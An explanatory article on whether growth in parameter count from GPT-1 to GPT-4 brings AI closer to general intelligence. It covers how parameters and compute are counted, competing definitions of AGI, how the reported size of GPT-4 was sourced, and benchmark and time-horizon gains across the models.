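# Does Adding Parameters, as from GPT-1 to GPT-4, Still Bring AI Closer to General Intelligence?

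## What is a parameter, and what would count as general intelligence?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. A neural network is a long calculation that turns input numbers into output numbers by multiplying and adding them with numbers the network stores. These stored numbers are its parameters, and training sets their values. Between 2018 and 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, went from a model with 117 million parameters (GPT-1) to one with a reported 1.8 trillion (GPT-4), and each larger model could do more than the one before. One could extrapolate that making models still larger would eventually produce artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which in its loosest sense is the ability to do the full range of intellectual work that people can do. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the era of ever larger models was ending.

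Arguments about whether adding parameters brings AI closer to general intelligence tend to conflate four claims. The mildest is that more parameters help. A broader claim is that scaling up training helps, which includes adding data and computation as well as parameters. Some people go further and hold that scale is the best use of the next dollar, and a few hold that scale alone is enough for general intelligence. Someone can be confident of the mildest claim and still reject the last. Distinguishing the claims requires a little vocabulary about how the models work and a much harder decision about what "general intelligence" means.

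### Predicting the next token

Language models handle text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues built GPT-1's vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges a frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new one. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* reports 40,000 merges. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several.

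The model takes a sequence of tokens and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. GPT-1 could take in 512 tokens at a time. Its training text came from more than 7,000 unpublished books. People didn't have to label this text, because the right answer is whichever token comes next in the book. This first stage of training is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. Radford and colleagues then adjusted GPT-1's parameters a second time on labelled examples of particular tasks, such as school exam questions. Training after pretraining is now called post-training.

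The parameters start as small random numbers. The computer runs a batch of text through the network, compares the predicted probabilities with the tokens that came next, and works out for each parameter whether a slight increase or decrease would have improved the prediction. It then shifts every parameter a little in the better direction and moves on to the next batch, so no engineer decides what any single parameter should be.

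### Where GPT-1's 117 million parameters are

GPT-1 is a transformer, the design behind all of OpenAI's GPT models. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. GPT-1 has 12 layers and a width of 768, which means each list is 768 numbers long.

Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, using four square tables of parameters, each as wide and as tall as the model's width. The feed-forward part then works on each token separately: one table expands the list to four times its length (3,072 numbers in GPT-1) and another shrinks it back. The four square tables hold 4 × width² parameters and the two feed-forward tables hold 8 × width², which makes 12 × width² for the layer. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give the rule for the whole stack:

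parameters ≈ 12 × layers × width²

For GPT-1 that is 12 × 12 × 768², or about 85 million.

The rest is mostly the token embeddings, a table with 768 numbers for each token in the vocabulary. With about 40,000 tokens, the table has 31 million parameters. GPT-1 reuses it to turn the last layer's output into probabilities, so it counts only once. A smaller table for the 512 positions in the sequence adds 0.4 million. The total is about 116 million, and minor terms that the rule leaves out bring it a little closer to the usual figure of 117 million.

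Embeddings make up about a quarter of GPT-1's parameters. Their share shrinks in bigger models because the embedding table grows in proportion to the model's width, while the layers grow with the square of the width. Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of their counts because the trends were cleaner without them, so two papers can correctly give different sizes for the same model. They also found that a network's shape matters little once the parameter count is fixed. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a model with 48 narrower ones. This is the main reason the parameter count is worth quoting on its own.

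### Loss

Loss is the average error in predicting the next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". With invented figures, a model might give "really" a probability of 5% after "I", "like" 20% after "I really", and "chocolate" 2% after "I really like". The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 3.0, 1.6 and 3.9, and their average, 2.84, is the loss on this sentence. A better model that gave "chocolate" 4% would lower the loss to 2.61.

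The loss is also called log-perplexity. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, here about 17, and is in effect the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. Radford and colleagues report a perplexity of 18.4 for GPT-1 on its corpus of books, which is a loss of 2.91. Blind guessing among 40,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.6. No model can reach a loss of zero on ordinary text, because many words could reasonably follow "I really like"; *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) includes a constant for this "irreducible" part of the loss.

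Losses can be compared only on the same text, and only with care when models split text into tokens differently. As Raschka points out, loss also measures how well a model predicts text, not how well it performs a task. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, nevertheless argues that developers should adopt loss as a shared measure of progress. Much of the argument over scale depends on how well a falling loss tracks rising ability, which is an empirical question.

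### Training compute, and two ways to count a model's size

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Kaplan and colleagues derive the usual estimate. Running one token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

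training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

"Training tokens" means tokens processed, including repeats, so all 100 of GPT-1's passes through its books count. The standard run of Kaplan and colleagues processed about 131 billion tokens. Training a model of 1.5 billion parameters on that many tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, or two weeks on a machine performing 10¹⁵ operations a second. This estimate leaves out the part of attention's computation that grows with the length of the text, which adds only about 6% for GPT-1 but more for very long sequences.

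All this assumes a dense model, which uses every parameter to process every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, layers contain many sub-networks, called "experts", and a small router sends each token through only a few of them. The size of such a model can be given as its total parameters or its active parameters, meaning those it uses on any one token. Compute depends on the active parameters, so the formula becomes 6 × active parameters × tokens.

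A hypothetical variant of GPT-1 shows how much total and active parameter counts can differ. If each layer's feed-forward part were replaced with eight experts of the same size, and a router picked two per token, the total excluding embeddings would rise from 85 million parameters to about 480 million, while the active count would rise only to about 140 million. The variant would have 5.7 times as many parameters as the original and use 1.7 times as much computation per token, though it would still have to keep all eight experts in memory. Saying that a model has "five times as many parameters" is therefore ambiguous unless the design is also described, and a chart that mixes dense models with mixtures of experts can exaggerate how much the computation per token has grown.

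### What people have meant by general intelligence

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes it more loosely, as AI that is "generally smarter than humans". According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), Altman had by April 2026 published new principles that put less emphasis on AGI than the charter did.

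The charter's definition has the advantage of referring to something measurable. In *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) raise two problems with it. Some abilities that most people would count as intelligence, such as artistic creativity or emotional understanding, have no clear price. Economic value also appears only when somebody puts a system to use, so a law or social custom could keep a fully capable machine from qualifying. Morris and colleagues would rather judge a system by what it can do than by what people have used it to do.

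"Levels of AGI" separates performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, from generality, which is how wide a range of tasks it does at that standard. It compares systems only with adults who have the relevant skill. For writing English, that means people who are literate and fluent in English.

| Level | Performance | Narrow system at this level | General system at this level, as of 2023 |
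|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Image generators such as DALL-E 2 | None |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

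To hold a general rating, a system must reach the standard on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Physical tasks are optional. Morris and colleagues then match other people's definitions of AGI to their levels. OpenAI's charter corresponds to Virtuoso, and several academic definitions correspond to Competent. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the chatbots of the day already were AGI, a position that corresponds to Emerging.

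The framework has a large gap, which Morris and colleagues acknowledge, because it doesn't specify the tasks or the share of them that a system must pass. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that it treats generality as all or nothing and propose five degrees instead, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on the framework's levels and tries to fill in the tasks with a taxonomy of human cognition. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar for general intelligence at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It adapts psychological tests designed for people to check ten areas, such as reasoning, memory and perception.

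All of these reward skill, however a system came by it. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that this is a mistake. With enough training data or enough built-in knowledge, a developer can "buy" any level of skill at a given task, and the skill then reveals little about how the system would cope with something new. A person who plays chess well must have learned it using general abilities, since nobody is born knowing chess, so for people the inference from skill to intelligence is fairly safe. For a machine it fails. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, which in simplified form comes to an average, over a range of tasks, of

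(skill reached × difficulty of the generalization) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

where the difficulty of the generalization is greater the further a task departs from what the system has already met. Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles that need very little background knowledge.

### Closer on one definition, no closer on another

Suppose a developer builds a model with ten times the parameters of its predecessor and trains it on ten times the text, and the new model writes better contracts and better code. It is closer to AGI by the charter's definition, provided it can do the work autonomously. It also performs better by the standards of Morris and colleagues, but it might not reach their next level, because each level requires a given performance on most tasks and the gains could all be in areas where the old model was already competent.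 Chollet's definition divides skill by experience, so the new model could easily score lower, because its skill has grown but its experience has grown tenfold.

That last verdict is due to the extra text and counts less against parameters than it seems to, because Chollet's fraction has no term for the size of the network. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models need less data than smaller ones to reach the same loss, which is a kind of learning efficiency. But that efficiency is in predicting more of the same sort of text, and it may not carry over to picking up an unfamiliar task, which is what Chollet cares about.

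Other views make it even harder to say that growth brings AI "closer" to general intelligence. Agüera y Arcas told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a *Scientific American* article of September 2026, that "we got AGI when we started to have language". On that view, the first large language models were already general, though barely articulate, and everything since has improved performance. Joscha Bach, an AGI researcher whom Musser also interviewed, expects a truly intelligent system to be much more compact than a human being and to have read far less. By that standard, a bigger model trained on more text, however capable, is a step in the wrong direction.

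*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tests one claim against the main types of AGI definition. The claim is that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It passed under a definition based on task performance, but failed under the levels of Morris and colleagues, the human-testing approach and Chollet's approach. Under the economic definition, it could not be judged without evidence of machines replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025 that newer models have made outdated, so the individual verdicts now deserve little weight. The disagreement among them is harder to dismiss, because the definitions measure different quantities and better models will not change that.

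The same confusion affects both predictions and announcements. Much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive comes from people forecasting different things, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said it had arrived. Neither named a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, and the field has no generally accepted test.

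## How much did the models grow from GPT-1 to GPT-4?

OpenAI published the parameter counts of GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 but has never published GPT-4's. The common claim that the models grew about 15,000-fold in under five years therefore depends on an unofficial figure for GPT-4. That figure also describes a different kind of model, a mixture of experts, which makes the growth from GPT-3 to GPT-4 hard to compare with the earlier steps.

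In the table, "published" means OpenAI gave the figure, "reported" means outsiders gave it without OpenAI's confirmation, and "estimated" means it was calculated from other figures.

| Model | Layers | Width | Parameters | Training tokens, counting repeats | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (2018) | 12 (published) | 768 (published) | 117 million (published) | 118 billion (estimated) | 8.3 × 10¹⁹ (published) |
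| GPT-2 (2019) | 48 (published) | 1,600 (published) | 1.54 billion (published) | 130 billion (estimated, very roughly) | 1.2 × 10²¹ (estimated, very roughly) |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 96 (published) | 12,288 (published) | 175 billion (published) | 300 billion (published) | 3.14 × 10²³ (published) |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 120 (reported) | 10,700 (estimated) | 1.8 trillion in total, 280 billion active (reported) | 13 trillion (reported) | 2.15 × 10²⁵ (reported) |

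The parameter count rose about 13-fold from GPT-1 to GPT-2, about 113-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and a reported 10-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

### GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI trained GPT-1 on about 5 GB of text for a month, using one machine with eight graphics chips. It put the computation at 0.96 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, so the total was 8.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. At about six operations per parameter per token, that implies about 118 billion tokens. GPT-1 went through its training text 100 times, so each pass was about 1.2 billion tokens, or roughly four characters per token. That ratio is normal for English, so the published figures are consistent with each other.

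GPT-2 had four times as many layers as GPT-1 and was about twice as wide. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) list four sizes of model, from 117 million to 1,542 million parameters. They call the smallest equivalent to the original GPT, and only the largest is GPT-2. Its training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three "karma" points, a rough sign that somebody had found the page worth reading. After cleaning, this corpus, called WebText, held about 8 million documents totalling 40 GB.

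GPT-2's training tokens and compute are much less certain. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, estimates the number of tokens in WebText by comparison with GPT-3's main corpus, which had 400 billion tokens in 570 GB. At that ratio WebText would have about 28 billion tokens, but at GPT-1's ratio it would have fewer than 10 billion. The number of passes through the text is also unknown. The table assumes a run as long as the standard one of Kaplan and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI with an enlarged version of WebText, so both figures could easily be wrong by a factor of several. GPT-2's actual run was too short to get the most out of the model, since Radford, Wu and colleagues found that its predictions on unseen text were still improving with more training.

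OpenAI published all the figures in the table for GPT-3. The model has 8 times as many layers as GPT-1 and is 16 times as wide, so the layers' parameters grew 8 × 16², or 2,048-fold, from 85 million to 174 billion. Embeddings make up a quarter of GPT-1's parameters but less than half a percent of GPT-3's. Between the two, other organizations had built models with 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters, and GPT-3 was ten times the size of the largest. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-1 takes up about a quarter of a gigabyte and GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes. That was far more than one chip could hold, so OpenAI had to split the network across many chips.

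Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained GPT-3 and seven smaller models on 300 billion tokens each. The smallest has 12 layers and a width of 768, the same as GPT-1. The standard estimate of training compute, 6 × parameters × tokens, gives 3.15 × 10²³ operations for the full-sized model, almost exactly the published 3.14 × 10²³. GPT-1's eight-chip machine would have needed about 300 years to perform that many operations.

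OpenAI trained GPT-3 on less than half of the 410 billion tokens in its filtered web crawl, but went through Wikipedia, which Brown and colleagues considered better text, 3.4 times. They wrote that they were training much larger models on many fewer tokens than was typical, based on the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues. From GPT-1 to GPT-3, the parameter count rose about 1,500-fold, while the number of training tokens rose only about 2.5-fold. It is therefore fair to describe the growth of OpenAI's models up to 2020 as growth in parameters.

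### What OpenAI withheld about GPT-4

GPT-4 followed almost three years later. In June 2023, OpenAI's leaders said that the company had spent a year after GPT-3 failing to beat it, and had then rebuilt its entire training software. The AI commentator Thompson (2023) quotes their remarks.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a transformer trained to predict the next token in public and licensed data, then trained further with human feedback. It omits the model's size, hardware, training compute and dataset, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". One chart shows that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, but the horizontal axis sets GPT-4's compute to 1, so readers can't work out the actual amount. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain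 Verticals* (2026), OpenAI has not published parameter counts for GPT-4's successors either.

*Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) tries to estimate GPT-4's size from that chart anyway. It assumes that GPT-4 followed the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues and that losses on computer code and ordinary language are comparable. This gives about 17 trillion parameters trained on about 28 trillion tokens. The paper considers that much text, about sixty times what was available for GPT-3, implausible and guesses instead that GPT-4 was closer to a mixture of experts. Later reports support that guess but put the parameter count at about a tenth of the calculated figure, which suggests how little anyone could infer from what OpenAI had released.

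### The 100 trillion rumour

The best-known estimate of GPT-4's size, about 100 trillion parameters, was also the worst. Andrew Feldman, who runs the chipmaker Cerebras, gave *Wired* that figure in August 2021 and attributed it to conversations with OpenAI. Feldman had a commercial interest in very large models. That same month, Cerebras announced hardware that could support networks of up to 120 trillion parameters, which Feldman called "brain-scale" (VentureBeat, 2021).

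By the end of 2022, a chart showing GPT-3 as a dot beside an enormous circle for GPT-4 had spread widely online. When an interviewer asked Altman about it in January 2023, two months before GPT-4's release, he called the chart "complete bullshit".

The 100 trillion figure is also hard to reconcile with GPT-4's reported training compute, at least for a dense model. Training that many parameters on only the 300 billion tokens that GPT-3 processed would have taken 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations, more than eight times the compute later reported for GPT-4. A mixture-of-experts model could have needed far less compute by using only a small fraction of its parameters at a time, but no later report gives a parameter count anywhere near 100 trillion.

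### Where the 1.8 trillion comes from

Ten days after GPT-4's release, Semafor's *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI* (2023) reported that the model had 1 trillion parameters. The article is about Musk's break with OpenAI and gives the number in one sentence. The reporter spoke to eight people about the break but didn't attribute the number to any of them, and OpenAI declined to comment.

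The next figure came from George Hotz, a hacker who founded the self-driving company Comma.ai, on the podcast Latent Space in June 2023. Hotz said he knew little about how OpenAI had trained GPT-4, only "some rough numbers on the weights" (another word for parameters), and he named no source for them. When a host suggested a trillion parameters, he replied that the model had 220 billion "in each head" and was an eight-way mixture.

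Other people multiplied eight by 220 billion to get 1.76 trillion, a figure that soon spread widely. That total is correct only if each expert has 220 billion parameters of its own. Hotz also described the design as the same model trained eight times. In the usual mixture of experts, the sub-networks share the attention part of each layer, which holds about a third of a dense model's parameters. If 220 billion was the size of one complete model, the total would be about 73 billion shared parameters plus eight times 147 billion, or 1.25 trillion. His remark is compatible with either total.

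The detailed account appeared on 10 July 2023 from SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip industry. Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, said that they had gathered information from "many sources". In the free part of the article they say only that the model is sparse and has more than a trillion parameters. The exact figures were for paying subscribers, and reached everyone else through a Twitter post, since deleted, that Thompson reproduces. According to that post, GPT-4 has:

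- about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers
- 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, of which the router picks two per token
- about 55 billion shared parameters for attention
- about 13 trillion training tokens, counting repeats
- about 2.15 × 10²⁵ operations of training compute, from about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips over 90 to 100 days.

These figures are fairly consistent. Sixteen experts plus the shared part come to 1.83 trillion parameters, and two experts plus the shared part come to 277 billion, which the post rounds to 280 billion. At six operations per parameter per token, training with those 277 billion parameters on 13 trillion tokens takes 2.16 × 10²⁵ operations. At the chip utilization given in the post, 32% to 36%, the hardware would deliver between 1.9 and 2.4 × 10²⁵. The cost fits slightly less well. At the assumed $1 per chip-hour, 90 to 100 days would cost $54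 million to $60 million, but the post gives $63 million. The figures were therefore not carelessly invented, but anyone who had the parameter and token counts could have calculated the compute, so the agreement is only weak evidence that the counts are right.

The leaked design is more like GPT-3 than its total parameter count suggests. One expert and the shared part together hold 166 billion parameters, a little less than GPT-3. If the layers have GPT-1's proportions, the width is about 10,700, which is narrower than GPT-3. The post also mentions a slimmer form of attention, which would make this estimate too low. On these figures, GPT-4 would be a network roughly the size of GPT-3, but somewhat deeper and with sixteen alternative versions of every feed-forward part.

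The last figure came from the chipmaker Nvidia. In a 2024 presentation, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, used a model labelled "1.8T GPT-MoE" (MoE stands for mixture of experts) as an example. Many viewers took it to be GPT-4, according to Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4*.

### How independent the reports are

Hotz and SemiAnalysis disagree about the design but arrive at nearly the same total, since 8 × 220 billion and 16 × 111 billion are both just under 1.8 trillion. The two accounts look more like retellings of the same facts than independent confirmation. In SemiAnalysis' version, two experts are active on any token, and together they have 222 billion parameters, close to the 220 billion Hotz gave for a single expert. Hotz also said that the model performs "16 inferences", which may be a garbled reference to sixteen experts.

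Soumith Chintala, a co-creator of the machine-learning software PyTorch, replied to Hotz that he "might have heard the same" and that people passed such information around but didn't want to say it aloud. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) treats reactions like this as support for the claim. They show that Hotz didn't make it up, but Chintala may have heard it from the same source.

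SemiAnalysis probably didn't get its information from Hotz. In January 2023, five months before the podcast, Patel asked in SemiAnalysis' *The AI Brick Wall* how much further dense models could scale. Patel and Wong say he also outlined GPT-4's design there. Hotz and SemiAnalysis could still have relied on the same insiders.

GPT-4 ran on Nvidia's chips, which gave Nvidia better access than anyone else outside OpenAI and Microsoft. Huang's slide is therefore the nearest thing to outside confirmation. But Huang didn't name GPT-4, and the 1.8 trillion figure had been public for eight months, so Nvidia could have borrowed it for a realistic example. Researchers have since adopted the number too. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024), written for the research group Epoch AI, uses 1.8 trillion as GPT-4's size without arguing for it, and such use adds no evidence.

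One of Patel and Wong's arguments doesn't rely on insiders. To generate a token, a chip must read from memory every parameter that the token uses. A dense model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, would require reading two terabytes per token. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, the best available in 2023, can read about 27 terabytes a second, so it can generate at most about 13 tokens a second for each user. Patel and Wong wanted about 33 tokens a second, enough for a very fast reader. OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at reading speed, on older chips, for six cents per thousand tokens. It could have spread a dense model over more chips, but that would have been hard to do at that price. GPT-4 therefore probably used far fewer than a trillion parameters per token, although this argument doesn't limit how many it had in total.

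The combined evidence makes it very likely that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts with more than a trillion parameters. Finer details, including the 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion training tokens, come only from the SemiAnalysis report.

### Most of the last step was data

If those details are roughly right, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was of a different kind from the earlier ones.

| Growth in | GPT-1 to GPT-3 | GPT-3 to GPT-4 (on reported figures) |
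|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1,500-fold | 10-fold |
| Active parameters | 1,500-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Training tokens | 2.5-fold | 43-fold |
| Training compute | 3,800-fold | about 70-fold |

Training compute doubled about twelve times between GPT-1 and GPT-3, and growth in active parameters accounts for ten and a half of those doublings. Compute doubled about six more times between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but active parameters account for less than one of those. Almost all the remaining growth came from processing more text.

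*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, published by DeepMind researchers in March 2022, gave OpenAI a good reason to change course. It estimates how much text a model of a given size should be trained on. For 175 billion parameters, two of its methods give 4.3 trillion and 12 trillion tokens, or 14 to 40 times what GPT-3 was trained on. For 280 billion, they give 7.1 trillion and 20.1 trillion, and the reported 13 trillion for GPT-4 lies between them. Thompson dates the start of GPT-4's training to about May 2022, so OpenAI could have acted on the result, though whether it did is a guess. The estimates are also for dense models. The leaked post argues that OpenAI should have used about twice as many tokens and was struggling to find enough good text.

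The 43-fold increase in tokens also overstates the growth in distinct text. According to the post, GPT-4 went through its ordinary text twice and its code four times, so only between 3.3 and 6.5 trillion of its 13 trillion tokens were distinct. GPT-3 repeated only its smaller collections, and about 240 billion of its 300 billion tokens were distinct. Distinct text therefore grew between 14-fold and 27-fold, still far more than the 1.6-fold growth in active parameters.

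As a first approximation, it is reasonable to attribute the improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-3 to added parameters. GPT-4's gains may have come mostly from longer training on more text, so attributing the improvement across all four models to parameters alone may overstate their effect.

GPT-4's inactive parameters are still useful, because different tokens go to different experts and the network as a whole can store much more than any one token uses. The leaked post mentions research in which models with 64 to 128 experts reached a lower loss than models with 16, and adding experts adds very little computation per token as long as each token still goes to only two. The tenfold rise in total parameters therefore probably helped in a way that the compute figures don't measure. Finding out how much would require training a dense model of 280 billion parameters on the same 13 trillion tokens and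 comparing it with GPT-4.

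## What did each larger model gain in ability?

Each larger GPT model scored higher on tests than the one before and, more importantly, needed less help. Researchers had to train GPT-1 separately for every task. GPT-2 could attempt some tasks without such training, GPT-3 could often learn a task from a few examples, and GPT-4 could pass many professional exams when given only the questions.

### From separate training to a few examples

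Radford and colleagues tested GPT-1 on 12 benchmarks. For most of them, they added a small output layer to the pretrained network and fine-tuned it, which means they trained the whole network further on labelled examples, going through them about three times. GPT-1 beat the best earlier result on 9 of the 12. Its average score fell by about 15 points when they skipped pretraining, so pretraining on books helped with quite different tasks. But a copy fine-tuned to answer exam questions was specialised for that task, and Radford and colleagues had to fine-tune the pretrained network separately to judge whether one sentence implies another.

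Radford and colleagues did not train GPT-2 for any specific task. They phrased each task as text for the model to continue, for instance by putting "TL;DR:" after an article to prompt a summary. The results were uneven. On CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100, which matched or beat three of four older systems that had learned from more than 127,000 examples. Its summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. It answered only 4% of a set of factual questions correctly, compared with less than 1% for the smallest model in the series. Most of the scores the team plotted rose with model size.

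GPT-3's advance was few-shot learning. The user writes several solved examples into the prompt, followed by an unsolved one, and the model continues the pattern. None of its parameters change, so whatever it picks up is gone when the prompt ends. Brown and colleagues tested this on arithmetic with all eight of their models. Here are the approximate results for four of them:

| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
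|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 5% | 1% |
| 6.7 billion | 12% | 1% |
| 13 billion | 56% | 8% |
| 175 billion | 100% | 80% |

The largest model hadn't simply memorized the sums. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit addition problems and found 17. The model also made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which suggests it was attempting the calculation. It got only 9% of five-digit additions right.

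It's less clear how much of this is learning. GPT-3 got 34% of three-digit additions right with no examples, 65% with one, and 80% with several. It evidently already had the ability, and the examples may mostly have helped it identify the task. Brown and colleagues admitted that they couldn't settle this. Their best evidence for real learning came from artificial puzzles that are rare in ordinary text. When random punctuation and spaces were inserted between a word's letters, GPT-3 recovered the word 8% of the time without examples and 67% with them. It almost never restored a word spelled backwards, with or without examples. The distinction matters under Chollet's definition of intelligence, which doesn't count recognizing a familiar task.

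GPT-3 also didn't beat GPT-1 at everything, despite being 1,500 times larger. On the high-school part of RACE, a set of reading questions from English exams in China, the fine-tuned GPT-1 scored 57% and GPT-3, working from examples in the prompt, scored 47%. They were almost level at choosing the right ending for a short story, with GPT-1 at 86.5% and GPT-3 at 87.7%. The extra size let GPT-3 do these tasks, and many others, without a separate round of training for each.

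*Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, an essay written for GPT-3's second anniversary, recalls an initial consensus among researchers that it was a waste to train a model over 100 times larger than GPT-2 for moderate gains on benchmarks. Opinion changed in the months after release as people tried the model and noticed its breadth, which had little weight in the benchmarks.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI introduced GPT-4, it compared the model's results on exams written for people with those of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. On the verbal section of the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, GPT-4 reached the 99th percentile and GPT-3.5 the 63rd. On an advanced school calculus exam graded from 1 to 5, GPT-4 got a 4 and GPT-3.5 a 1. But GPT-4 did very badly on some exams. On the AMC 10, a mathematics competition for schoolchildren, it scored 30 out of 150,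 which is the average score for random guessing and slightly less than GPT-3.5 got.

The most widely repeated claim was that GPT-4 had passed a simulated US bar exam, the licensing test for lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. It scored 298 out of 400, while GPT-3.5 scored 213. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, accepts that GPT-4 passed but disputes the percentile. The 90th percentile seems to come from comparing GPT-4 with people who took the exam in Illinois in February. Many of them had failed in July, so they were weaker than the usual candidates. Martínez estimates that GPT-4 was at about the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays among first-time takers. Among those who passed, it was at about the 48th overall and the 15th on the essays.

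The correction matters to the question of general intelligence. Under the levels of Morris and colleagues, GPT-4 should be compared with people qualified to practise law. By that standard it was on the border of their Competent level, while the original claim would have made it look Expert. Either way, it improved greatly on GPT-3.5, whose score of 213 is a clear fail everywhere.

For roughly a year, GPT-4 also topped the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. No later model has led for much more than three months, according to Epoch AI, which maintains the index.

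### Two measures that span several models

Most benchmarks are useful for only a model or two, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100%. MMLU has stayed useful for longer. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) introduced it, with nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that specialists in each subject would score about 90%.

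The other measure is the time horizon, devised by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. It expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can handle, where the length is the time a skilled person needs. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe the procedure:

1. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one is to make a trading program run 30 times faster.
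2. They paid professionals to do most of the tasks against the clock and averaged the times of those who succeeded. Where nobody had a usable time, they estimated one.
3. They had each AI model attempt each task about eight times, with software that lets it run commands and see the results.
4. For each model they fitted a curve giving its chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*.

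The curve is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*β*)

where *h* is the time horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the chance is exactly 50%. For GPT-4, METR's current estimates are a horizon of 4 minutes and an 80% success rate at 37 seconds, which implies a *β* of about 0.74. The same curve then gives GPT-4 roughly a one-in-four chance on a 16-minute task and one in eight on an hour-long task. The horizon has nothing to do with how long the model itself works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that the times are those of a capable newcomer to the project, and that somebody who already knew the code would usually be faster.

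| Model | MMLU | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 32%, after fine-tuning | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 44% | 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | 70% | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 86% | 4 minutes |

The figures for the three older models are less certain than the one for GPT-4. OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so Kwa and colleagues tested later models that the company advertised as equivalent. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the test to 228 tasks and cut the estimate for GPT-4 from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes, but it didn't retest the older models. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting fault that tended to lower the estimated horizons of weak models, and GPT-4's estimate now rounds to 4 minutes.

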